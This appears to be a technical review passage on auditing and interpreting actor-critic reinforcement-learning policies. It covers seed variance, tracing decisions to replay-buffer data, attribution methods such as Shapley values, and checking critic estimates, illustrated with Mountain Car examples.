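The smallest actor that Mastikhina and colleagues trained had two hidden layers of eight units each, instead of the usual 256. For Mountain Car, a SAC actor of that shape would have 114 weights and biases, few enough to fit on a page, compared with 67,074 for the usual actor.

The team tried three smaller actors, with 32%, 5% and 1% of the usual number of weights, and trained each with 10 seeds. The critics stayed at full size but also got worse. As the actor shrank, the critics' error on data from a separate run rose relative to their error on the training data, which is a sign of overfitting. Their estimates also fell below those of critics trained with a full-sized actor, and the actors chose less varied actions. The team attributes the small actors' poor exploration to these low estimates and the narrow range of actions.

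They then replaced the minimum of the two critics' estimates with the mean or the maximum, in both the targets and the actor's loss. This restored much of the lost performance on many tasks. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, small actors trained this way sometimes beat a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. Layer normalization, weight decay and several other changes to the critic often raised the estimates too but did little to improve returns, so higher estimates alone do not explain the recovery.

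The mean also helped when a full-size actor received only a third of its usual inputs. The benefits were smaller with camera images as input. The experiments used one suite of tasks and standard settings, so a developer cannot assume that the mean will help a small actor on other tasks or with other settings.

One operation in the critic, which is not deployed with the policy, can therefore determine whether a policy small enough to inspect is also good enough to use. If a small actor trained with standard SAC fails, the developer may be wrong to conclude that the task needs a large network. An auditor who is told that no smaller policy would work should ask how the developer combined the critics.

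### The same code with different seeds

Repeating a run with the same seed can give exactly the same policy. *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on a robot simulator, trained policies to make a simulated aircraft hover, and five runs with one seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds produced no identical checkpoints, and their final returns had a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean. Exact repetition requires control over the whole system, because even the order in which the hardware schedules calculations can change the result.

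Differences between seeds can be much larger than 7%. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten policies for a simulated running robot with the same on-policy algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the ten into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. A statistical test found a significant difference between the two averages (p = 0.0016).

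In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) found that starting weights explained little of the variation in scores for a relative of DDPG that learns from camera images. They trained pairs of policies with the same starting weights and the same first data, but with independent randomness afterwards. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated.

In experiments with 40 seeds per task, much of the variation on some tasks came from a few runs that never learned at all. In the failed runs of a walking task, the actor's outputs were stuck near their limits. The actor produces each action with tanh, whose slope is 1 − a² at action a. At an action of 0.999, the slope is about 0.002, so the critic's signal is about 500 times weaker when it reaches the weights than it would be at an action of zero. Successful runs often started with outputs near the limits too,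 but escaped.

Keeping the signals in the last hidden layer at a fixed size largely solved the problem on that task. The standard deviation of the score fell from 350 to 7, and the mean rose from 769 to 962. With further fixes, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of its original value. One of these fixes, for tasks with rare rewards, used the mean of the two critics in the targets and kept the minimum for the actor. Part of the variation between seeds therefore came from a defect in the one design tested.

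A fixed policy can also give different results from run to run. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) ran each trained policy 256 times and measured the typical distance of its returns from their median. For TD3 policies on a simulated four-legged robot, this distance was 0.74 with only the usual randomness and 144 with sensor noise added.

Both kinds of variation appear in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which trained a real robot arm to imitate human demonstrations, without an actor-critic method. With the same training recipe and 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while another succeeded in none and again in none when retested. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but the same saved policy succeeded in 2 of 10 six days later. A single test of each seed could not have separated differences between policies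 from differences between test days.

### Training policies to behave alike

Two policies can earn similar returns by behaving differently. Hussing and colleagues therefore compare the policies' actions instead of their scores. They train a policy with each of 10 seeds, collect the states that these policies visit, and compute how far the action distributions of each pair differ in those states. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged over both directions. They apply it to SAC's normal distributions before the tanh. For one action and two distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it reduces to:

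```
difference in one state = (m₁ − m₂)² / (2σ²)
```

If one policy has a mean of 0.5 and the other a mean of −0.5, the measured difference between the policies is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 50 when σ is 0.1. Policies therefore score as more alike when they are more random, even if their means do not change.

Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED) uses the fact that policies tend to be more similar when they are more random. Consider policies that choose among finitely many actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. If two runs' Q-values differ by at most D in a state, the logarithms of their action probabilities differ by at most 2D/α, with half of this bound coming from the Q-values and half from the sums that normalize the probabilities. With D = 4 and α = 40, no action can be more than about 1.22 times as likely under one policy as under the other. But a temperature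 this high may also make both policies nearly random, so the temperature should fall once the runs agree.

One run cannot see another's Q-values. QED uses the disagreement between its own two critics as a substitute:

```
α(s) = D(s) / (k · d),   limited to the range from α_min to α_max
```

D(s) summarizes the larger gaps between the critics over eight actions drawn from the policy, d is the number of action components, and k sets how strongly disagreement raises the temperature. The lower limit is SAC's usual self-adjusting temperature. Across tasks, early disagreement between the critics within a run predicted disagreement between seeds fairly well (R² = 0.77).

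Like SAC's fixed temperature, these settings depend on the scale of the rewards. Hussing and colleagues used an upper limit of 0.2 and values of k from 0.1 to 0.4, on tasks with a reward of at most 1 per step. In Mountain Car, which gives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, the temperature with k = 0.4 would stay at the upper limit until the critics' estimates differed by no more than 0.08.

The experiments applied QED to SAC with layer normalization, and to a variant that also trains its critics on transitions from a learned model of the dynamics, on 18 simulated tasks. QED cut the differences between seeds by about a factor of 100, and with a well-chosen k the returns did not fall. The strongest settings reduced the variant's return by about 5% and plain SAC's by more than 10%. The spread of returns across seeds shrank by up to half for the variant. It did not shrink for SAC, because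 some runs still failed outright.

Extra randomness alone lowers the KL measure, so the team also compared the actions the policies took in actual runs, which became more similar too. In a running cheetah task, three policies trained in the usual way started with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while three QED policies all started with a wide jump. In harder tasks with many joints, however, the KL difference often stayed above 1, a level the team considers important for similar behaviour over many steps.

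### Why a finding about one checkpoint does not transfer

A proof, a plot or an explanation describes one set of weights. If retraining reproduces those weights exactly, as *GzDRL* did with a fixed seed, the finding still holds. Otherwise, the new policy is a different function. For example, one Mountain Car policy might start by moving left and never touch the wall, while the retrained one starts by moving right and hits the wall before climbing to the goal. Both would pass a test that checks only whether the car reaches the goal, but a proof that the first car never touches the wall does not apply to the second.

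Networks that behave identically can still have different explanations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks on the same data to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi, changing only the seed. An exact check of each network's reachable states showed that 82 of them behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs. Yet these networks differed in which inputs most affected their outputs. The fuel level ranked second for some, and the taxi's horizontal position ranked second for others.

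The differences became visible when Gross and colleagues tested five of the 82 networks on seven jobs instead of five. One always succeeded, two never did, and the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.94 and about 0.18. The taxi has only six possible actions, and its networks learned by imitation, without a feedback loop. In actor-critic training, the seed also affects which data the policy learns from, so there is even less reason to expect a retrained policy to match the original.

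This also makes it harder to learn from a repair. Suppose a developer adds a penalty for hitting the wall and retrains once with a new seed, and the new policy no longer hits the wall. The penalty may have worked, or the new seed may have led to a policy that would have avoided the wall anyway. To find out which, the developer has to train several seeds with the penalty and several without it. Any retrained policy that goes into a machine also needs its own checks. A computer can repeat proofs and tests on the new weights, but a person who understood the old network by reading it has to start again.

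## Can a decision be traced to experiences in the replay buffer?

An inspector who has the replay buffer can ask which of its transitions led the policy to push the Mountain Car left when it is at −0.5 and moving left. The usual way to make the question exact is to compare the trained agent with one trained without a given transition:

```
influence of transition e  =  L(agent trained without e) − L(agent trained on everything)
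```

L can be any number computed from the networks, such as the return, the critic's average error or the force in one state. Suppose L is the force in the state above, which is −0.8 for the full agent and −0.3 for the agent trained without e. The influence is then 0.5, so training on e moved the force half a unit to the left.

The direct way to measure a transition's influence is *leave-one-out* retraining, which means deleting that transition and training again. With one update per step, a run of N updates stores about N transitions, so testing all of them takes about N² updates. That is 2.5 billion updates for a Mountain Car run of 50,000 steps and a trillion for a run of a million steps.

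### Masks instead of retraining

Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, avoid the retraining with a method called PIToD (policy iteration with turn-over dropout). They build the actor and the critics of a SAC agent from sets of 20 small networks, and each transition trains only some of them:

1. The program gives each transition a *mask*, a random list of 20 zeros and ones that switches about half of the small networks off.
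2. Whenever training draws that transition, the program uses only the switched-on networks to compute the target, the critic's estimate and the actor's action. It updates only those networks.
3. To estimate the agent without the transition, the program flips the mask and runs only the networks that never trained on it. It then compares their L with that of the full set.

In early trials, a single transition had a negligible influence on performance, so the team gave one mask to each block of 5,000 consecutive transitions. In Mountain Car, a block would cover at least five attempts, so the method could trace behaviour to a stretch of training but not to a single push of the car.

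A smaller version with four networks and two blocks shows how the masks work and where they leak:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for block A | on | on | off | off |
| Mask for block B | on | off | on | off |

Networks 3 and 4 stand in for an agent that never trained on block A. But when network 3 trains on block B, its target comes from the slow copies of networks 1 and 3. Network 1 has learned from A, so some of A's effect reaches network 3. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that the flipped networks are free of the omitted data's influence, but the proof assumes that each transition dominates the networks its mask switches on. In their longest runs, each small network trained on about 150 of the 300 blocks, so the assumption can hold only roughly.

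PIToD is much faster than leave-one-out retraining. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with arms, PIToD took about a day and a half (1.4 × 10⁵ seconds). The team estimated that leave-one-out retraining would take more than 462 days (4 × 10⁷ seconds), even with one retraining per block. Retraining once per transition would take 5,000 times as long, or more than 6,000 years.

### What the sign test checks

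Hiraoka and colleagues tested PIToD's accuracy by measuring *self-influence*, which is how training on a block of data affects the networks' fit to that same data. Critic networks trained on a block should have a smaller error on it than those that were not. Similarly, actor networks trained on a block should choose actions in its states that the critic rates more highly. The team counted how often the estimated influence had the expected sign, which would happen half the time by chance.

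| Simulated robot | Critic: correct signs | Actor: correct signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | over 90% | over 70% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | over 90% | over 80% |
| Ant (four legs) | over 90% | over 80% |
| Humanoid | over 90% | over 90% |

These results show that the masks confine much of a block's direct effect to the networks that trained on it. They give little evidence about whether the estimates match leave-one-out retraining. An estimate that is a thousand times too large still has the correct sign, and a network that fits a block better may not achieve a higher return. The retraining time was also an estimate, so the test did not compare PIToD's estimates with results from agents actually trained without a block.

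### Repairs, early experiences and planted data

If the estimates are useful, removing the most harmful block should improve a poor agent. Hiraoka and colleagues ran ten trials per robot and tested this on the two with the lowest returns. They found the block whose flipped mask raised the return the most, then used only the networks that the flipped mask switches on. In Hopper, the average return rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000, and some of the harmful experiences involved stumbling or falling. They also applied the procedure to the critic in the two trials with the largest estimation errors, which cut the error measure on Humanoid from about 30 to about 20.

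The repairs are weaker evidence about the data than they may seem, because each flipped mask also selects a different subset of the small networks, and the procedure keeps the best of up to 125 subsets in Hopper. Some subsets may perform well for reasons unrelated to the missing block. Random masks that belong to no block would be a useful comparison. The search also took as many as three million extra simulator steps to measure the return of every subset.

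The PIToD experiments also showed that older transitions had the largest self-influence on the critic, and that this influence grew as training went on. The actor showed no clear pattern of this kind. On Humanoid, older transitions also often made the critic's estimates less accurate. A full buffer drops its oldest transitions first, so the buffer left at the end of a long run may lack the data that influenced the critic most.

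In another experiment, the team planted 5,000 corrupted transitions halfway through training, with each reward reversed and multiplied by 100. PIToD estimated that these transitions strongly influenced the critic's fit in seven of eight tasks. It also estimated that they reduced the critic's estimation error, although an auditor might expect them to increase it. The team suspects that the corrupted data hindered learning from other transitions. An auditor looking for tampered data should therefore examine any block with an unusually large influence, positive or negative.

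PIToD has to be part of training from the start, so an auditor who receives an ordinary SAC agent and its buffer can't apply the masks afterwards. Training a second agent with masks would show which data influenced that agent, not the original. Switching off half of the networks also tends to make learning worse, although the design with 20 small networks and layer normalization reduces this effect.

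### An exact answer for a simple driving agent

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces decisions exactly for a much simpler agent that drives a simulated car. The agent stores its Q-values in a table instead of a neural network, and its state consists of seven features, such as speed and distance to an object, each divided into a few levels. It chooses among nine actions, which combine left, straight or right steering with throttle, coasting or braking. The results therefore do not carry over directly to a network that outputs a continuous force.

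The program logged every update to the table. Repeating the updates in the same order, from the same starting table and with the same step sizes, reproduces the trained agent exactly. The team then replayed the log with changes to its *bad experiences*, meaning steps with events such as a collision, leaving the road or passing too close to an object. One replay skipped these updates, and another kept them but removed their penalties. The table gives the number of successful drives from 40 test starts in the three training stages where the changes mattered:

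| Stage | Full log | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with four turns | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the agents differed by at most two starts. Removing only the penalties did more damage than skipping the experiences in the first two rows, probably because the dangerous action still earns credit for the distance it covered, which can make it look attractive. In the full task, the bad experiences made up 22% of the updates. The team did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so part of the effect may come from the amount of data removed.

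To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at the last moments before an edited agent failed on a drive that the full agent completed. They picked a state where the two agents would act differently and searched for the smallest group of bad experiences responsible. In 46 of the 47 such decisions they found, editing a small group of experiences made the full agent switch to the failing agent's action, and in 25 a single experience was enough.

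In one state, for example, the full agent brakes and steers left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead in that state had taken the car off the road. The full agent's Q-value for braking left is 6.14 higher than for accelerating straight. Without the update from that one experience, it is 1.49 lower, so the agent goes straight. With the update but without its penalty, it is 0.48 higher, so the agent still brakes left. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 change, and the rest comes from the end of the episode and the other rewards.

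Removing the same number of bad experiences at random from elsewhere never changed the decision. This is expected in a table, because each update changes a single entry. However, removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state also changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so the bad experiences were not always the only explanation. Many choices in the full task were also near ties, which small edits can easily reverse. The median gap between the two highest Q-values was 0.009.

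The team also let a failing agent drive up to the explained decision and then gave control to the full agent. The full agent reached the goal in three of nine valid cases, whereas the agent without the explaining experiences failed in all nine. In the other six cases, the full agent took over one to four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover.

A small tabular version of Mountain Car with an added penalty zone shows a limit of explaining one decision at a time. The explained decision was the first one, and it was the same with the full log and both edited logs. But each agent with an edited log later entered the penalty zone twice before reaching the goal, so the bad experiences did affect the rest of the route.

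Researchers could use such an agent to check approximate methods, because its replay gives the correct answer for a fixed log. With a neural network, each edit would require another full training run. Every update also changes weights that affect many states, so there may be no small group of transitions that explains a decision.

### What a fixed log leaves out

Replaying the log without a transition leaves all later data unchanged. In real training, an agent that had not learned from that transition would have acted differently afterwards and collected different data, because the actor, critic and buffer form a feedback loop.

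In Mountain Car, for example, the policy may reach the goal a thousand more times after its first success, and all of these successes go into the buffer. If an inspector deletes the first one and replays the rest, the final policy will hardly change. But if the agent had never learned from the first success, it might have settled on doing nothing, and the other thousand might never have happened.

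Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates the two effects. For a small change in how much the agent learns from one record, the effect on the final policy's performance is:

```
total effect  =  average over futures of (effect if the later data stay fixed)
               + sum over futures of (change in the future's probability) × (final performance after it)
```

A "future" here is one possible sequence of later data. Replay measures only the first line, so a full removal can matter even when replay shows no effect. Suppose that after the first success, the agent learns to reach the goal in 90% of futures, earning a return of 90 in those and 0 in the rest. If ignoring the first success lowers that share to 60%, the expected return falls by 0.3 × 90 = 27.

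Rege proves that replaying a fixed log cannot, in general, recover a record's total effect, because the log doesn't show how the environment's data would change if the agent changed. Two environments can give identical replay results for every possible fixed log, with the same original probabilities for each future, and still differ in the total effect. In a two-step task with two actions, a record can appear harmful on the fixed log but turn out to have helped once its effect on later data is counted.

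In the same simple task, the gap between the two measures is smaller if no action's probability is close to 0 or 1 and the learning rate is small enough. The bound on the gap then shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate cuts the bound to a quarter.

Logged data can also be enough if the agent affects future data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known. An inspector can then reweight each recorded future by how much more or less likely the changed agent would be to take the same actions. Mountain Car meets the first condition because its physics does not depend on the policy's weights. But each future's weight is the product of one probability ratio per step. If each ratio is 1.001, the product after 10,000 steps is about 22,000, so a few recorded futures could dominate the estimate. The method also requires that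 the original agent could have produced every future that the changed agent might.

A compromise is to let the data respond to the change for a limited number of rounds and then keep the rule for collecting data fixed. Rege bounds the error from the omitted rounds. The theory does not yet cover DDPG, TD3 or SAC directly. To cover them, it would have to treat the contents of the replay buffer as part of the agent's state and the random draws from the buffer as separate events.

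### Local attribution for PPO

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, ask a narrower question that avoids most of this difficulty. PPO works in rounds, each with its own batch of data. Within a round the data are fixed, so the team asks how each record in the latest batch moved the policy from one checkpoint to the next. The score of a record is:

```
score  =  sum over updates that use the record of  ∇f(θ) · ∇J(θ; record)
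```

J is the record's part of the objective that PPO maximizes, and f is the behaviour to explain. For a single decision, f is the logarithm of the probability of one action in one state. The score is positive when learning from the record also makes that action more likely. For example, with only two weights, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, −1) give a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so learning from the record makes the action slightly more likely.

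Hu and colleagues used this score to trace how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the highest-scoring records were mostly ones in which slowing down had turned out better than expected or another action had turned out worse, regardless of the traffic situation. Later, the highest-scoring records came from situations similar to the one being explained. Near the end of training, the scores were mostly noise. An inspector who has only the last batch may therefore find no meaningful explanation for a behavior the policy learned much earlier.

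A second version of f, which stands in for the return, identifies records that harm learning. In a small grid task, these records tended to have wrong estimates of how good the action was, often with the wrong sign. Filtering out harmful records let PPO match its usual performance in 20% to 67% fewer training rounds across several tasks, while random filtering made learning worse. The scores are therefore useful for choosing data, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear counterfactual meaning. The scores can't be used to determine what the policy would have been without a given record.

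*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the scores over several rounds and estimates how a record changes later data. In a lunar-landing task, some records that looked harmful within one round helped in the long run. The team also compared the scores with actual retraining. For two consecutive rounds of PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, a running robot, they removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records. They retrained 32 times without each set and let the new policies collect their own later data.

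The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the sets was only 0.19 on Ant and 0.22 on HalfCheetah. With a one-round score like that of Hu and colleagues, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.14. Including the effect on later data made almost no difference on these two tasks, but it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69 in a small grid task where the team removed single records. Liu and colleagues note that the effect of one record is generally so small that random variation between retraining runs hides it.

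DDPG, TD3 and SAC do not train in such rounds. They may draw the same transition dozens of times, with different versions of the networks. A score for one round would miss most of these uses, and tracing the transition's effect through every update would require far more saved checkpoints than developers usually keep.

### The same data under another algorithm

Influence also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of 50 recorded runs contributed to the final controller. They used a linear task whose equations match a mass pushed along a flat track, with position and velocity as the two state variables. Runs with more varied movement tended to contribute less under a basic learning rule (correlation −0.38), but more when the team rescaled the states to make the updates more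 stable (+0.29). An auditor therefore can't label a recording as good or bad for training without knowing the algorithm.

Adding up the scores of individual recordings also does not reliably give the effect of removing them together. With all 50 runs, the controller's return was about −16,000. Removing the 20% with the lowest leave-one-out scores lowered it to about −49,000, while removing 20% at random lowered it to about −37,000. To find out whether a stretch of data caused a behaviour, an inspector has to remove the whole stretch at once. For an actor-critic agent, this means going back to a checkpoint from before the stretch, leaving those transitions out, and letting the agent collect new data from there, again with several seeds for each version.

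## What can be learned by looking inside the trained networks?

An inspector can explain a policy from its past experience by replaying the buffer, but can also study the saved networks without reference to their training, starting with the actor.

### Which input mattered?

*Attribution* methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Take a very small actor for Mountain Car, with x for position and v for velocity:

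```
u = 100·v − 5·(x + 0.5)
force = tanh(u)
```

The first term pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, and the second pushes it back towards −0.5. Together they still rock the car up the hill. When the car is at position −0.7 and moving left at 0.02, u is −2 + 1 = −1 and the force is −0.762.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is how fast the force changes with each input. In this state it is 42 for velocity and −2.1 for position, but the 20-fold difference in size is not a fair measure of relative importance because the inputs have different units. Multiplying each gradient by the full range of its input (0.14 for velocity and 1.8 for position) gives 5.9 and −3.8, a ratio of only 1.6 in size. Plots of such gradients are called saliency maps. Most of the examples that Cheng and colleagues survey come from video games, where every input is a pixel and so has the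 same units.

Gradients also shrink where tanh is flat. When the car passes position −0.5 moving left at 0.04, the force is −0.999, but the gradient for velocity is 0.13. Velocity alone makes the force nonzero there, yet the small gradient makes it look almost irrelevant.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid this by comparing the state with a baseline. They start from the baseline inputs, switch them to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. The credit of an input is its average change over all possible orders. With two inputs there are two orders:

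```
credit of v = ½ · [ f(x, v) − f(x, v₀) ]  +  ½ · [ f(x₀, v) − f(x₀, v₀) ]
```

Here f is the force, and x₀ and v₀ are the baseline. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual force and the baseline force. For the car at −0.7, two reasonable baselines give very different answers:

| Baseline | Force there | Credit of velocity | Credit of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| At −0.5, at rest | 0 | −1.244 | +0.482 |
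| At −0.5, moving left at 0.04 | −0.999 | +0.134 | +0.103 |

Velocity pushes the force strongly to the left with the first baseline and slightly to the right with the second. Both results are correct, because the first row shows why the car gets a push to the left at all, and the second shows why that push is weaker than a faster car would get. *Integrated gradients*, which average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the state, also need a baseline. With the car at rest as the baseline, they give −1.523 and +0.762, so the numbers depend on the method even when the baseline is agreed.

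A single baseline state is somewhat arbitrary. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, instead average the policy's action probabilities over the visited states that match the known inputs. The same method works for forces, but when inputs are related, it can give credit to an input the network never uses. Suppose a policy pushes at full force in the direction of motion and ignores position. In its runs the car moves right 60% of the time, so the average force is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but at position 0.4 it always moves right. At that position, knowing either the position or the velocity is enough to predict a force of 1, so each receives a credit of 0.4.

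The alternative is to draw the unknown inputs from all visited states, regardless of the known inputs. Position then gets 0 and velocity gets 0.8, which matches the network's formula. However, this requires running the actor on impossible states, such as a car at 0.4 moving left at 0.07. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the first version, but their framework allows both. In either version, the number of subsets to evaluate grows from 4 for two inputs to 131,072 for 17, so practical tools use random samples.

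The same calculation works on a critic, but the result is easy to misread. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, points out that the result explains the critic's estimate, not the agent's performance. Hiding velocity from the critic changes only its prediction, while hiding it from the actor would change the forces and therefore the return.

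### A different linear rule in each region

Many actors use ReLU units, which output zero unless their weighted sum is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network before the final tanh is a single linear formula. Suppose the small actor above also has a unit that switches on to the right of 0.2 and adds 10 · (x − 0.2):

```
left of 0.2:    u = 100·v − 5·x − 2.5
right of 0.2:   u = 100·v + 5·x − 4.5
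```

The two formulas agree at 0.2, so the force doesn't jump there, but the effect of position changes sign. A gradient therefore describes the rule in one region and may be wrong just outside it. Each first-layer unit divides the plane of positions and velocities along a straight line. A standard SAC actor has 256 of these units, which can divide the plane into up to 32,897 regions, and the second layer divides those further.

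Trained networks fall far short of such limits. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) counted the boundaries between linear regions that simulated robots cross as they move. The study used PPO to train actor networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units, and computed exactly where each unit switches along the straight line between consecutive states. The number of crossings grew roughly in proportion to the number of units, and depth made only a moderate difference.

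The team then took a run of the finished policy and counted how many boundaries earlier versions of the network had along the same path. For HalfCheetah, the count rose by only about 50% during training. Runs with random actions crossed boundaries at about the same density as runs of the finished policy. Training therefore added little detail where the policy operates, and Cohan and colleagues conclude that training mostly adjusts the formulas. With SAC, the density started higher, fell and then rose again, but the final pattern was similar.

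The number of regions is also a poor measure of how complex the behaviour is. Networks trained to imitate the PPO policies reached similar returns with far fewer crossings between regions, although they also started from a different kind of random weights. The practical benefit for an inspector is more limited. At any moment of a run, the inspector can read off and check the exact formula in use, much like one setting of a conventional controller that switches between linear rules.

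### Phases in a running robot

Legged robots repeat the same movements, so a long run might reduce to a short cycle of phases that a person can name. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for such phases in a TD3 policy for HalfCheetah. They recorded 5,000 steps, placed the states on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states close together, and grouped them into clusters. They chose ten clusters because that number made the next cluster most predictable from the current one.

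Nine of the ten clusters had a clear successor. From the tenth, in which the robot was in the air, it moved to one of two clusters about equally often (276 and 244 of 546 steps). One led back to the start of a short cycle, and the other led through an extra landing and jump. The team also fitted a readable surrogate to each cluster that adds up one curve per input. These surrogates explained between 61% and 90% of the variation in the torques and fit worst when the front leg landed.

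At the branch, the body's tipping speed contributed much more to the torques in states that led to the extra jump than in states that did not. The team interprets this as evidence that momentum determines which route the policy takes. But they sorted the states by what happened next, and a robot tipping back quickly may land differently whatever the policy does. A direct test would be to change the tipping speed that the actor receives, without changing the body's real motion, and check whether the route changes.

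A follow-up by Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, extended the method to TD3 policies for Ant and Walker2d. They clustered each step by its state, its action, and the next state and action. They introduced a score from 0 to 1 that is high when steps often leave their cluster and mostly move to the same next cluster. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 on Ant, from 0.78 to 0.85 on HalfCheetah, and from 0.007 to 0.023 on Walker2d. Part of this increase is expected because the new method uses the score to choose the number of clusters. On Ant, though, the extra information raised the score to 0.30 even with the old rule for choosing that number. The Walker2d result is weak because nearly every step stays in its cluster.

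Both papers present the phases as internal structure that the policy has learned. Neither examines the network's hidden activations or tests the effect of changing anything. The clusters come from recorded states and actions, which an outsider could collect without the weights. Any machine that runs in a steady rhythm, even one with a handwritten controller, would probably give a similar cycle. The phases are a useful summary of the behaviour, but they are not yet evidence about how the network produces it.

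### Neurons that match a concept

Analysing single neurons does require the weights. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, matched each neuron to a logical formula such as "left leg on the ground and right leg on the ground". They studied a lunar-landing agent that chooses among a few engine commands, so it has no actor with continuous outputs. They split each input into four intervals at the points where the agent's value estimates changed most, then searched for the formula that best fitted the states in which the neuron was active. The score is the Jaccard similarity:

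```
J = (states where the neuron is active and the formula is true)
    / (states where at least one of the two holds)
```

One neuron matched the two-leg formula with a score of 0.984, which makes it a good detector of having landed. Another matched a longer formula with a score of 0.999. The paper describes this second neuron as a detector of high-energy states, but the formula's thresholds don't support that description. The formula is true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the sideways speed is between −0.34 and 0.48, which includes a craft hovering gently. The neuron would be better described as detecting when the craft is in the air, with a few exceptions.

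Neurons that are nearly always active can also score highly by chance. If a neuron is active in 95% of states and an unrelated formula is true in 95% of states, their expected score is about 0.90. Matches were weaker in wider networks, which is partly why the team chose layers of 64 units. A standard actor with 256 units per layer may therefore be harder to label.

To test one neuron, Jiang and colleagues moved the lander from the right of the landing pad to the left. The neuron switched off and the agent changed engines, as the formula predicted. However, moving the lander affects every neuron that depends on position. To find out whether this neuron caused the change of engines, they would have had to move the lander while holding the neuron at its old value, or change the neuron while leaving the lander in place.

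Researchers have gone further with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, have billions of weights, and learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. Their neurons tend to mix many concepts, so Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal signal as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned set. They gave a feature a name such as "the gripper closes next" only if the name was right at least 90% of the time the feature was active. Many of the names were still accurate when tested on new episodes. An earlier study found that most features in such models respond only to a narrow set of episodes, but Ahmed and colleagues attribute that result to how the study built and named its features. These results don't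 show that a small actor trained with SAC or TD3 has similar features.

### Is the critic right about the policy?

The critic is a record of what training expected from each action, and an inspector can check it. The procedure is to run the finished policy, add up the discounted rewards from each step onwards, and compare the sum with the critic's estimate at that step. Suppose the car is 50 steps from the goal at full force:

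```
measured return = 0.99⁴⁹ × 100 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹)
                = 61.1 − 3.9 = 57.2
```

A critic that gives 65 here is 7.8 too high. Mountain Car has no randomness after the start, so one run of a deterministic policy is enough for each state, but a system with random disturbances needs many runs per state. When a run stops at the time limit, the measured returns for its last few hundred steps are unreliable because they leave out rewards that would have come after the cutoff. SAC's estimates include the entropy bonus from later steps, so the measured return has to include it too, and the runs have to sample forces from the policy.

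Some errors in value estimates can be detected without running the policy. In Mountain Car, the discounted return cannot exceed 100 or fall below −0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10, so any DDPG or TD3 estimate outside that range must be wrong.

A small training loss is a much weaker check on the critic than measured returns, because the loss mostly compares the critic with its own estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every estimate is 5 too high, the target is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 too high, and the critic misses it by only 0.05.

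Ordinary runs test the critic's estimates only for actions the policy takes. Explaining a choice often requires estimates for other actions too, for example to show that pushing left was better than pushing right. But the experiment by Hussing and colleagues showed that the critic's estimates are least reliable for actions that are rare in the replay buffer.

With the simulator, an inspector can test those actions directly by putting the car in the chosen state, applying a different force once, letting the policy take over, and measuring the return. This return is by definition the Q-value of that force, so repeating the test for five or ten forces gives the true curve to compare with the critic's. The slopes matter more than the heights because the actor followed only the slopes. If the replay buffer was saved, counting the stored transitions near each state and force shows where the critic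 had data to learn from.

### Separate predictions for separate rewards

One number for the expected return hides what the critic expects to happen. An estimate of 57 in Mountain Car could mean a late arrival with little fuel or an earlier one with more. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the prediction by reward term. Their version of SAC, called SAC-D, gives each critic network one output per term, and the outputs add up to the usual Q-value:

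```
Q(s, a) = w₁·Q₁(s, a) + w₂·Q₂(s, a) + …
```

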